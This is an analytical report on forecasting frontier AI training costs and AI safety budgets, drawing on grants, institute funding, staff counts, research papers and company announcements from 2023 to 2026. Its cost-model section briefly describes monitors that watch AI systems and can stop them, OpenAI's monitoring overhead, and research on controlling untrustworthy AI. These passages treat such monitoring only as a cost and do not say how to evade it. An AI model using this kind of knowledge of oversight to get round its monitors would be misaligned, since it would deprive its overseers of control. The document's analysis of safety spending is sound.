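Whether the forecast counts as correct could still depend on which of the paper's two wordings is used. The abstract says that the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, while the main text says that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about a billion. An announced model that cost $900 million would satisfy only the main text's version. A secret run costing over a billion could satisfy the abstract's version, but it wouldn't count toward the main text's because that covers only announced models. If a developer announces a model without enough detail to estimate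 its cost, neither version can be scored with much confidence.

The same study's power trend, extended from Gemini Ultra, reaches one gigawatt for a single training run in early 2028. In September 2026, Epoch AI's ranking of data centers put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, then the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. That figure is the capacity of the whole site, which can also serve customers and run many smaller jobs, so it doesn't show that the forecast came true more than a year early. The trend for a single run gives about 310 megawatts for that month, a third of the site's capacity.

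GPT-4.5 allows a rough check of the power trend, which gives 92 megawatts for its release date. Training it took an estimated 63,000 H100s. If each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, together they need about 90 megawatts. The number of chips could be anywhere from 40,000 to 100,000, so the close match is partly luck. No one has published the power used by a later record run.

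### Aschenbrenner's clusters

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years. He expected the 2026 cluster to have about a million H100-equivalents, draw a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. The 2028 cluster would have ten million H100-equivalents, draw ten gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions, and by 2030 the largest cluster would cost more than a trillion.

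His 2026 figures were good. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and at $38 billion per gigawatt a site of its size would cost about $36 billion. His 2028 figures look too high. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, and the largest site planned for that year has about 2.3 gigawatts. A developer could link several sites, but would need more than four of that size to reach ten gigawatts.

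These are acquisition costs, so they don't contradict the much lower amortized forecasts. A $36 billion cluster could complete dozens of billion-dollar training runs before it wore out. As with the power forecast, a cluster of the right size doesn't show that anyone has used all of it for one model.

### Short and long horizons

The table compares the forecasts that gave a number for a date now past. The last column divides each forecast by the known outcome.

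| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Known outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | 2018 | 9 × 10^28 FLOP by 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,000 |
| Cotra | 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | $500 million | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | $35 million by end of 2024 | $50 million | 0.7 |
| Cottier, faster trend | 2023 | $60 million at start of 2025 | $50 million | 1.2 |
| Cottier, adjusted | 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | $500 million | 0.8 |
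| Amodei | 2023 | $1 billion in 2024 | $50 million | 20 |
| Amodei | 2023 | $10 billion in 2025 | $500 million | 20 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | 1.5 million | 0.7 |

Outside analysts' forecasts for two or three years ahead were mostly within a factor of two of what happened, though checking six months later or using a different rule for dating a run could raise the error to a factor of five or ten. Only two five-year forecasts have results, and those results differ enormously. Cotra's forecast required spending to grow about threefold a year from the record at the time, while Brockman's required computation to grow more than tenfold a year. Choosing the wrong growth rate caused much larger errors than misjudging the starting cost.

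No forecast with a horizon beyond five years has reached its target date. The only one that already has a result, the superforecasters' figure for 2050, failed within three years. The forecasts for 2040 therefore have no record of success to support them. The table also contains fewer independent tests than rows, because CSET extended OpenAI's trend and Cottier used Cotra's threshold.

Brockman's forecast and the superforecasters' figure for 2050 were clearly wrong. Amodei's forecast of a $10 billion run at OpenAI or Anthropic was also wrong if he meant the cost of the computing used. His forecast of a billion-dollar run in 2024 can't be scored, because it was true of hardware purchases, apparently false of amortized cost, and uncertain for unreleased models. These measures of cost can differ widely. *Report on frontier model training* estimates that renting the hardware for GPT-4's final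 run would have cost about $60 million, but it puts the total investment at half a billion dollars and predicts that models in the near future will cost around a billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said only that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which could fit several of these measures.

Forecasters could prevent most of these disputes by stating which cost they mean, whether they date a run by its training or its release, and whose estimate will settle the question. For example, they could forecast the highest amortized cost on Epoch AI's list among models released by a certain date. Anyone could score that forecast, but the answer would depend partly on which developers disclose enough to be included.

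## What is known about spending on AI safety

Forecasters can use Epoch AI's list of training cost estimates for individual models, but nobody keeps a comparable list of AI safety spending. Some funders publish their yearly grants, governments announce budgets for a few institutes, and outsiders count safety staff and papers. These sources define safety differently, and most cover only two or three years.

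### What counts as safety work

Georgetown University researchers who track AI publications had to write their own definition of AI safety because no widely accepted standard existed, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools*. The cases that are hard to classify are large enough to change any total.

Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and it also turns a raw text predictor into a product people will pay for. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025, credits OpenAI with contributing to safety by inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. A developer that also considers this training a contribution to safety could report part of the cost of training every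 model it sells as safety spending.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its answers. Their work might expose hidden aims in a model, but it can also help engineers improve a product. One reader of McAleese's overview objected that such work may even increase the danger, because AI that people can steer is more useful and developers will build more of it.

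*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) identified 2,328 safety papers at the main machine learning conferences, almost half of which were about interpretability (657) or alignment training (457).

Security and content moderation are also hard to classify as safety spending. Protecting a model's weights makes a dangerous model harder to steal, but a company would also do it to protect its property. Blocking abusive material is a routine cost of running an online service, yet similar filters can stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. McAleese counts only research on risks from advanced AI and leaves out privacy, fairness and disinformation. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm whose count of safety staff appeared in Mint, also included people who work on security or try to keep chatbots from driving users into psychosis.

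### Philanthropic grants

The best series in dollars comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so the $351 million was about a third of that year's total.

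A log-linear fit to these three totals, with 2026 entered as $1 billion, gives growth of 2.4 times a year. This happens to be the rate Cottier and colleagues found for training costs, but their 90 percent interval was 2.0 to 2.9, compared with 1.4 to 4.3 for the fit to three points. The 2026 total includes $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August alone. Without that month, the total would be about $650 million and the fitted growth 2.0 times a year. One grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was almost as large as everything committed in 2024.

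Commitments also differ from annual spending. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. These grants come to at least $138 million in commitments but only about $58 million a year in spending. They also show how broad the category of safety spending is, since Epoch AI's work includes estimating training costs.

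Outside estimates of Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding can differ widely from its own figures. McAleese counted $63.6 million for 2024 in the public grants database, well under half of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports. His definition is narrower, and the database may not have listed every grant when he made the count. For 2025, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives $400 million, somewhat more than the funder's own figure, because it counts all public grants from two broader funds. An analyst who used McAleese's figure for 2024 and the bulletin's for 2025 would find sixfold growth in a year when the funder's own commitments doubled.

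McAleese's overview has a longer yearly series, covering several funders up to 2024. The total rose by an average of about $13 million a year, but unusual donors caused jumps. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, awarded an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt shortly afterward, and the fund may not have paid all of the money. McAleese left out a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. That gift was about twice the total of all the AI safety grants he attributes to Open Philanthropy since 2017.

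The bulletin covers more funders, but only for 2025 and 2026, and the second year is a forecast. These are the five that it expects to give the most among those active in 2025, plus the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
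| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The totals imply 3.3-fold growth in a year, from $535 million to $1.75 billion. However, the bulletin estimates Longview's 2026 giving by doubling the increase over the first half of the year, and it bases the OpenAI Foundation's figure on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all its causes. Longview's figures can also include other risks. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says the organisation directed more than $50 million in 2025, including for its nuclear work.

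Adding funders together can also count the same money twice. Coefficient Giving supports smaller organisations that make grants of their own, and the bulletin doesn't remove these transfers. Similarly, the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy.

### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Whether these figures are consistent depends on how many years the £240 million covers. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes three years of funding for the institute's parent department. Spread over three years, the £240 million would come to £80 million a year. Highways Magazine's *Spending review 2bn AI action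 plan* dates the government's wider AI programme from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Over those four years, the institute would get £60 million a year, which is closer to the reported budget.

In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, although it spreads a smaller grant to the AI Economics Institute over three years. If the £120 million also covers three years, the AI Security Institute's annual budget rises to about £106 million. If the institute spends it all in one year, that year's budget is £186 million.

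The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government funded with £100 million in 2023, so there have been three large announcements in four years. They don't form a yearly series, and the institute's purpose has changed. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reports that ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and focused it on national security and crime.

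A broader definition of security would also raise the British total considerably. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry association techUK, puts the autumn package for "AI security" at more than £415 million, of which only £120 million goes to the institute. The rest includes a biosecurity programme, a national cyber defence system and a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure.

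The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mint gives its budget as $10 million a year. That figure seems to come from the statement accompanying the 2026 budget, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. The statement allows "up to" $10 million for the centre's work, so the figure is a ceiling. It also requires at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. Counting all of that research would make the American figure more than five times as large.

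The president's budget requests can't fill in the missing years because Congress may provide a very different amount. For 2026, the administration asked for about $833 million for all of NIST and Congress provided $1.85 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The request for 2027 is about $800 million.

### The number of people in the field

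McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 300 in technical research and 100 in other areas. These estimates imply that technical staff grew by an average of 26 percent a year and the whole field by 40 percent.

McAleese calculated the growth curve differently. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. He fitted an exponential curve to the technical organisations from 2010 to 2025 and found that staff grew by 21 percent a year and the number of organisations by 24 percent. For non-technical work, a straight line fitted well. He describes its slope as about 30 percent annual growth, but a straight line adds the same number of people every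 year, so the percentage falls as the field grows.

The data behind the technical curve has only one staff estimate for each organisation, along with the years it opened and closed. Each organisation therefore seems to be counted at its 2025 size from the year it was founded, which would give DeepMind 30 safety researchers when it started in 2010. Adding up the table this way gives 386 technical staff for 2022, while McAleese estimated 300 at the time. Some of the gap may come from organisations he discovered later. But a curve built from founding dates can't show how fast existing teams hired, and much of a growing budget goes to that hiring.

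McAleese fitted an exponential curve in 2022 that projected 484 technical staff for 2025, a fifth below the 604 he later counted. The comparison is an imperfect test of the curve because the list of organisations had changed.

Readers also said that some entries were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that the center had 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed in the table. The table lists 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The Berkeley researcher also pointed out that the analysis misses many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety outside specialised organisations.

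### Staff and spending at the developers

In March 2026, Glass.ai counted 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most 3.4 percent of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. A Bloomberg columnist had commissioned the count after the companies declined to provide numbers, and Mint republished it. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It interpreted safety work generously, including people with general job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

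OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the count was too low. Anthropic said that all its key teams work on safety as part of their jobs, and that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The objection is reasonable because the count was based on public profiles, which may not mention what someone works on. But none of the companies gave its own figure, so outsiders can't tell how large the undercount is. The count could also be too high in places, because bug bounty participants are not necessarily staff.

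Even so, Glass.ai's count of 373 is about three and a half times what McAleese had found about six months earlier. He listed 105 people at three of the companies: 40 at Anthropic, 40 at DeepMind and 25 at OpenAI, including governance staff at the last two. The companies were hiring, and Glass.ai also counted xAI, but most of the difference must come from different methods. If Glass.ai's 373 replaced his technical staff at the three companies, his total for the whole technical field would rise from about 600 to about 890.

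The definition matters even more for spending. In his funding overview, McAleese assumes that each safety employee costs Anthropic $600,000 a year, including overheads. The first two rows below apply that cost to existing counts. The other two illustrate how broader definitions could change the estimate, using the headcount of roughly 5,300 that thezvi found in Anthropic's IPO filing and the company's compute costs for the first half of 2026.

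| What counts as safety at Anthropic | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count, 2025 | 40 | $24 million |
| Glass.ai's count, March 2026 | 119 | $71 million |
| A tenth of all staff time, September 2026 | 530 | $320 million |
| The same, plus 5 percent of compute for training, research and internal use | 530 | $910 million |

The highest figure is 38 times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from the choice of definition, though some reflects the company's growth over the year. Assigning 5 percent of the compute to safety adds more than eight times the cost of everyone Glass.ai identified.

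Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the filing's published cost figures gives no amount for safety, so it can't be used to tell which row is closest. McAleese estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Conjecture spent a total of $32 million a year on safety, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. At $600,000 a person, Glass.ai's 373 people would cost about $220 million. That is about seven times McAleese's estimate, but the two figures are a poor basis for a trend because they cover different companies and use different ways of finding safety staff.

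### Research papers

In 2024, Semafor reported Georgetown's finding that safety accounted for about 2 percent of AI research. The researchers had trained a machine learning model to find relevant articles in a large database, using a very broad definition of safety. From 2017 to 2021, the share was 5 percent among American authors and 1 percent in China. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* updated the data to the end of 2023 and counted about 45,000 safety articles since 2018. The number published each year had roughly quadrupled over that period, but the share was still about 2 percent because AI research as a whole had also grown.

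Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* has the most recent tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, but they are hard to combine with the earlier data. The update attributed 30 percent of its articles, or about 13,500, to American organisations. The later tables give 11,829 American articles, 21 percent of the total. Because American output was growing, dropping 2018 and adding 2024 should have increased the American count. The database or the classification method must have changed, so a jump between editions may not reflect any change in research output.

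*How much of ML research is about AI safety* avoids this problem by applying one method to every year. A language model classified the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three large conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. The safety share rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent, growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The 2019 data include only 9 safety papers, so classifying a few papers differently would noticeably change the growth rate. The 2026 data don't yet include NeurIPS.

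More safety papers don't necessarily mean larger safety budgets. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a connection to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers without such a connection, and universities presumably pay many of them from general research budgets. The study also leaves out blog posts, reports and unpublished work, which make up much of what safety organisations produce.

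The developers' own publications have a further bias. *Safety blogs* fits curves to the share of safety work among 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which it classifies by title. A company can raise that share without spending more on safety by keeping more of its other research secret.

### Data points available for a fit

| Series | Yearly values | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
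| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 3, the last a projection | Same category each year |
| *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | 2, the second a forecast | Method varies by funder |
| McAleese's grant totals | Yearly to 2024 | One definition, incomplete coverage |
| UK institute's funding | 3 announcements, 1 annual budget | Remit changed in 2025 |
| US centre's funding | 1 | Upper limit only |
| McAleese's staff counts | 2, with other years reconstructed | List of organisations changed |
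| Glass.ai's staff count | 1 | No earlier count |
| Georgetown's articles | Yearly, in several editions | Editions don't match |
| Conference papers | 8, the last incomplete | Same method each year |

The conference papers are the best data for a regression, but they have no fixed cost, since one may need a few weeks of a student's time and another may need thousands of chips. McAleese's grant totals are in dollars and cover more years than Coefficient Giving's, but they stop just before Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025. Joining the two series would create a jump of more than $100 million in 2024, apart from any change in giving.

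The data on developers cover only one year. If Glass.ai repeated its count, searching the same sources in the same way, the results would show whether safety teams are growing faster than their companies. Measuring spending would require the companies to publish their safety staff and computing separately, along with a definition that stays the same from year to year.

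## Can safety budgets be forecast

Without a long record of safety spending, a forecaster can still estimate safety budgets in dollars by taking a growth rate from existing counts, assuming that safety takes a fixed share of a better-known budget, or adding up the costs of the work itself. The resulting estimates differ by far more than training-cost forecasts do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safety effort within weeks, which none of the three methods would have predicted.

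### Extending the safety series

McAleese's counts imply that technical safety staff grew by about 25 percent a year, while Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year. If safety budgets followed the staff and research compute followed Anthropic's total, the ratio of one to the other after *t* years would be

Ratio(t) = Ratio(0) × (1.25 ÷ 4)^t

After three years, safety budgets would have doubled and research compute would have grown 64-fold, so the ratio of safety budgets to research compute would be 3 percent of its starting value. A company that started out spending a tenth as much on safety as on research compute would end up spending 0.3 percent as much.

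Other published growth rates would produce very different forecasts. Coefficient Giving's commitments fit a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, and OpenAI's research compute was projected to grow 1.8 times between 2024 and 2025.

| Safety growth per year | Research compute growth per year | Ratio after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times (technical staff) | 4 times (Anthropic) | 3% of the start |
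| 2.4 times (Coefficient Giving) | 4 times (Anthropic) | 22% |
| 1.25 times (technical staff) | 1.8 times (OpenAI) | 33% |
| 2.4 times (Coefficient Giving) | 1.8 times (OpenAI) | 237% |

The rates come from different organisations, and no one company has published both. But the method's results range from near-disappearance to more than a doubling, depending on which two series the analyst picks, so it is of little use for forecasting.

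The 3 percent result also compares a number of people with a sum of money, which leaves out the chips that safety researchers use. Suppose a safety team starts with $40 million for pay and $40 million for computing. Each year its pay grows 25 percent and its computing budget quadruples, as everyone else's does. After three years the team costs $2.6 billion, and the ratio of its cost to research compute spending has fallen only to 52 percent of the starting value.

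The calculation also requires the research budget to grow 64-fold. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost an estimated $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or $11.9 billion a year, and 64 times that is about $760 billion a year. The company's five largest computing contracts with stated amounts average $103 billion a year for all purposes. If two-thirds of that went to research, research spending would grow about sixfold from its current level, and the safety ratio would fall to a third of its starting value.

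The 3 percent figure mostly reflects a bad model, so it is more useful as a warning about hiring than as a forecast. If safety teams kept growing at their past rate while computing grew at Anthropic's rate, each safety researcher would have about 30 times as much research computing to keep up with after three years. Companies, employees and legislators would notice long before then, and some of them would act on it.

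### A fixed share of research spending

Tying safety to research spending avoids the vanishing ratio by assumption. The forecaster chooses a share and multiplies. For Anthropic's $5.9 billion half-year, the results are:

| Assumed share | Safety budget for the half-year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | $59 million |
| 10 percent | $590 million |
| One-third | $2.0 billion |

The largest budget is 33 times the smallest, even though both assume the same research spending. Uncertainty about whether research compute will grow by a factor of 1.8 or 4 each year produces a fivefold range after two years. Better forecasts of research spending would therefore remove the smaller part of the uncertainty.

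The staff count is not enough to determine what share of computing went to safety. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about 2 percent of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. If safety staff used as much computing as the average employee, they would have used about $130 million in the half-year. If their share were 10 percent, each would have used about four and a half times the average. That is possible, since many employees in sales or law hardly use research computing.

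In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. This phrase describes the share without a number, and readers could take 5 percent or 40 percent to be substantial. It also refers to effort rather than money, and informing the public costs far less than training a model.

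The assumption that safety receives a constant share of spending can still be tested against growth rates. Tom's Hardware's estimates of Anthropic's training, research and internal compute rose from $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion in a year. If safety had received a tenth of the total both times, its budget would have grown from $120 million to $593 million, nearly fivefold. No safety series from the same period rose that fast under a consistent definition. Evidence from research papers is mixed on whether the share stays constant. Safety's share of all AI articles stayed flat, but its share at the main conferences rose steeply.

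A company that announces "10 percent for safety" could mean 10 percent of several different budgets, so a forecast needs to define the budget as carefully as the percentage. Ten percent of Anthropic's entire compute bill for the half-year is $895 million, which is 50 percent more than 10 percent of the research portion. Ten percent of the research budget including salaries would be a different amount.

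### Tests, monitoring and security

The third approach applies a parametric model, like those that engineers use, to safety work. A simple version is

Safety cost = tests × cost per test + monitored compute × monitoring overhead + staff + outside audits

The number of tests depends on how many models a developer trains, how many versions of each it checks and how many dangers it checks for. The cost of one test is harder to extrapolate, because published prices have both risen and fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the slower rate, a test that costs $10,000 today would cost $400 in two years. But the paper notes that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from using more expensive models.

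Safety testers usually want to know what the newest model can do, so the rising price matters more to them. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and testers pay for every word. Wiggers (2025) reported in *The rise of AI "reasoning" models is making benchmarking more expensive* that the testing company Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 testing OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks, compared with $109 for the older GPT-4o. These are small sums, but tests of agents that work for hours cost much more per attempt, and testers need many attempts to detect rare behaviour.

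Prices can also drop abruptly with a new release. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware, partly because of a lower price and partly because of better efficiency. A developer testing its own model pays for the computing rather than the list price, so only the efficiency gain would lower its costs.

Monitoring can cost far more than testing because it continues for as long as the AI system runs. A monitor is software, often another model, that checks what an AI system is doing and raises an alarm or stops the system. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used. Such an overhead grows with the compute being monitored, unlike the cost of a fixed-size team.

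The table applies the formula to a developer with Anthropic's half-year spending of $5.9 billion on research and internal compute. All inputs except that figure, the 20 percent overhead and McAleese's $600,000 per employee are assumptions made for the example.

| Cost driver | Assumption | One-tenth of compute monitored | All compute monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5 models, 4 versions of each, 100 tests at $10,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
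| Staff | 250 people | $75 million | $75 million |
| Outside auditors | 20 people | $6 million | $6 million |
| Monitoring | 20 percent overhead | $119 million | $1,190 million |
| Total | | $220 million | $1,290 million |

Monitoring makes up more than half of the smaller budget and over 90 percent of the larger one. Doubling the number of tests would hardly change either total. The forecaster mainly needs to know how much of its computing the developer monitors. That is still the developer's decision, but it is narrower and easier to observe than "the share that goes to safety".

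The example also assumes that monitoring runs on additional compute. A developer short of chips would have to take that compute from other work. If monitoring added 20 percent to the compute needed for every workload, a sixth of the developer's chips would be running monitors, and its research would slow down even if its total spending stayed the same.

Security spending is harder to express as a quantity times a price. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If each fix took four hours of staff time, the total would be about 40 years of full-time work, or $24 million. At one hour each, the fixes would cost $6 million. But the count depends on how hard the company looks, and AI tools now find such flaws in large numbers across the industry. Anthropic is also setting up highly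 restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own. Those projects could cost much more than the fixes and would not be included in a count of flaws.

### Audits required by law

A driver-based forecast handles audit costs better than a trend line does. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. A trend fitted to earlier years would miss this new cost, but an analyst adding up individual costs can include it starting in 2028.

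The price of the audits is still a guess. Twenty auditors at $600,000 each would cost $12 million a year, about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's current spending on research and internal compute. Audit costs depend more on the number of companies and models than on the amount of compute they use. If Anthropic's spending on research and internal compute quadrupled and the number of auditors stayed the same, the audits would cost only 0.025 percent of that spending. A law that only requires an audit therefore does little to keep total safety spending in line with research spending.

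Federal legislation could require much more safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model, started using one internally, or released one. If a developer trained and used three models internally for every one it sold, that change alone could triple or quadruple the number of assessments.

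How thorough the work has to be matters at least as much as how often it happens. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports audited risk reports but doubts that a law can specify one that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already wrote a compliance document for California's law that is separate from its own safety policy. An audit that only checks paperwork might take a few people one month. Evaluators inside the company cost it more because it also has to protect its trade secrets from them. thezvi thinks that, for this reason, both Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators less access than they promised.

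A developer's safety budget would also depend on who pays for oversight and testing. Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers share the costs of the state's oversight office. If a federal agency tested models at public expense, the cost would appear in the government's safety budget instead of the developer's.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known safety budget at any developer began in July 2023, when OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced the promise in *Introducing Superalignment*, along with a new "superalignment" team that would try to solve the problem within four years.

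The pledge covered only the computing OpenAI had secured at the time, so it was much smaller than it first appears. Suppose OpenAI's computing tripled each year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for its compute spending. If the first year's computing is 1, the four-year total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40. If the team received 20 percent of the first year's amount every year, it would get 0.8, or 2 percent of the total. If it received that amount only once, to spend over four years, it would get 0.5 percent. Both figures would be higher if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, as it could have.

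The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The team disbanded soon after Sutskever quit, as OODA Loop's *the two people shaping the future of openais research* notes. OpenAI has not published figures on how much compute the team used.

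An analyst who used the 20 percent figure in a 2023 forecast would have been recording an intention. Altman has since been open about changing his mind. In a magazine profile summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he said that some people want a leader who sticks with one view, but that things in his field change extremely quickly. A forecaster should probably discount any multi-year safety pledge from a company run that way, unless a contract or a published account of the spending backs it up.

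### The reallocations of 2026

OpenAI's safety effort grew again after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI explained that developing and testing more capable models internally had become riskier. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

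Second-hand reports put the shift in September at 5 to 10 percent of OpenAI's compute. That would be worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year, based on the $50 billion that Brockman said the company would spend on compute in 2026. Even the lower amount is more than the $1.75 billion that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected from the six funders in the last section's table combined. If the percentage refers only to research compute, the value could be half as large, and if the shift was temporary, the yearly figure is misleading. The reported share is too uncertain to use as a data point, but it suggests how much one decision could change the total.

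David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, describes the company's approach to safety as reactive, fixing problems only when they emerge (his essay is summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). He is a critic who has just left, but the order of events in 2026 fits his description. If he is right, OpenAI's safety spending follows its accidents, so forecasting the budget would require forecasting them.

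If safety spending depends on whether a serious incident occurs, it would be a mistake to publish an average forecast. Suppose a company spends 2 percent of its research compute on safety in a quiet year and 8 percent after a serious incident, and each is equally likely. The average forecast is 5 percent, which will be wrong by 3 percentage points either way. Publishing both scenarios with a probability for each would be more honest and more useful.

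In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause, as Constantin reported. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next generation of models, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

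Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur. At 25 percent growth a year, a team of 119 people, Glass.ai's figure, would take about 2.7 years to add 100 more. Anthropic is adding that many at once, though some of those reassigned may already have spent part of their time on safety.

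At McAleese's figure of $600,000 per person, moving 100 Anthropic employees from improving models to safety work shifts $60 million a year from one budget to the other. The company's total payroll may not change, because it already employed them, so an outsider looking at total spending would not see the shift.

The delay could easily cost more than the people. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay costs about $530 million in sales. That figure depends on the assumed tenth, and some of those sales may be delayed rather than lost. Amodei calls the company's delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a company would not normally book lost sales as safety spending, so even a complete record of safety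 budgets would omit them.

Outsiders can't be sure that the delay cost anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have used the time for post-training anyway. Another commenter listed the transfer of researchers to safety work as one of several costly steps beyond the delay. The transfer is easier to check than the cost of the delay, since a later staff count like Glass.ai's might detect it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but this is weak evidence because other news could have moved them.

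It is also unclear how long these measures will last. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A forecaster could reasonably expect the additional staff to remain through early 2027. After that, they might stay, return to their old teams or become the first of several hundred, but predicting which means guessing what Anthropic's managers will decide.

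### What developers ought to spend

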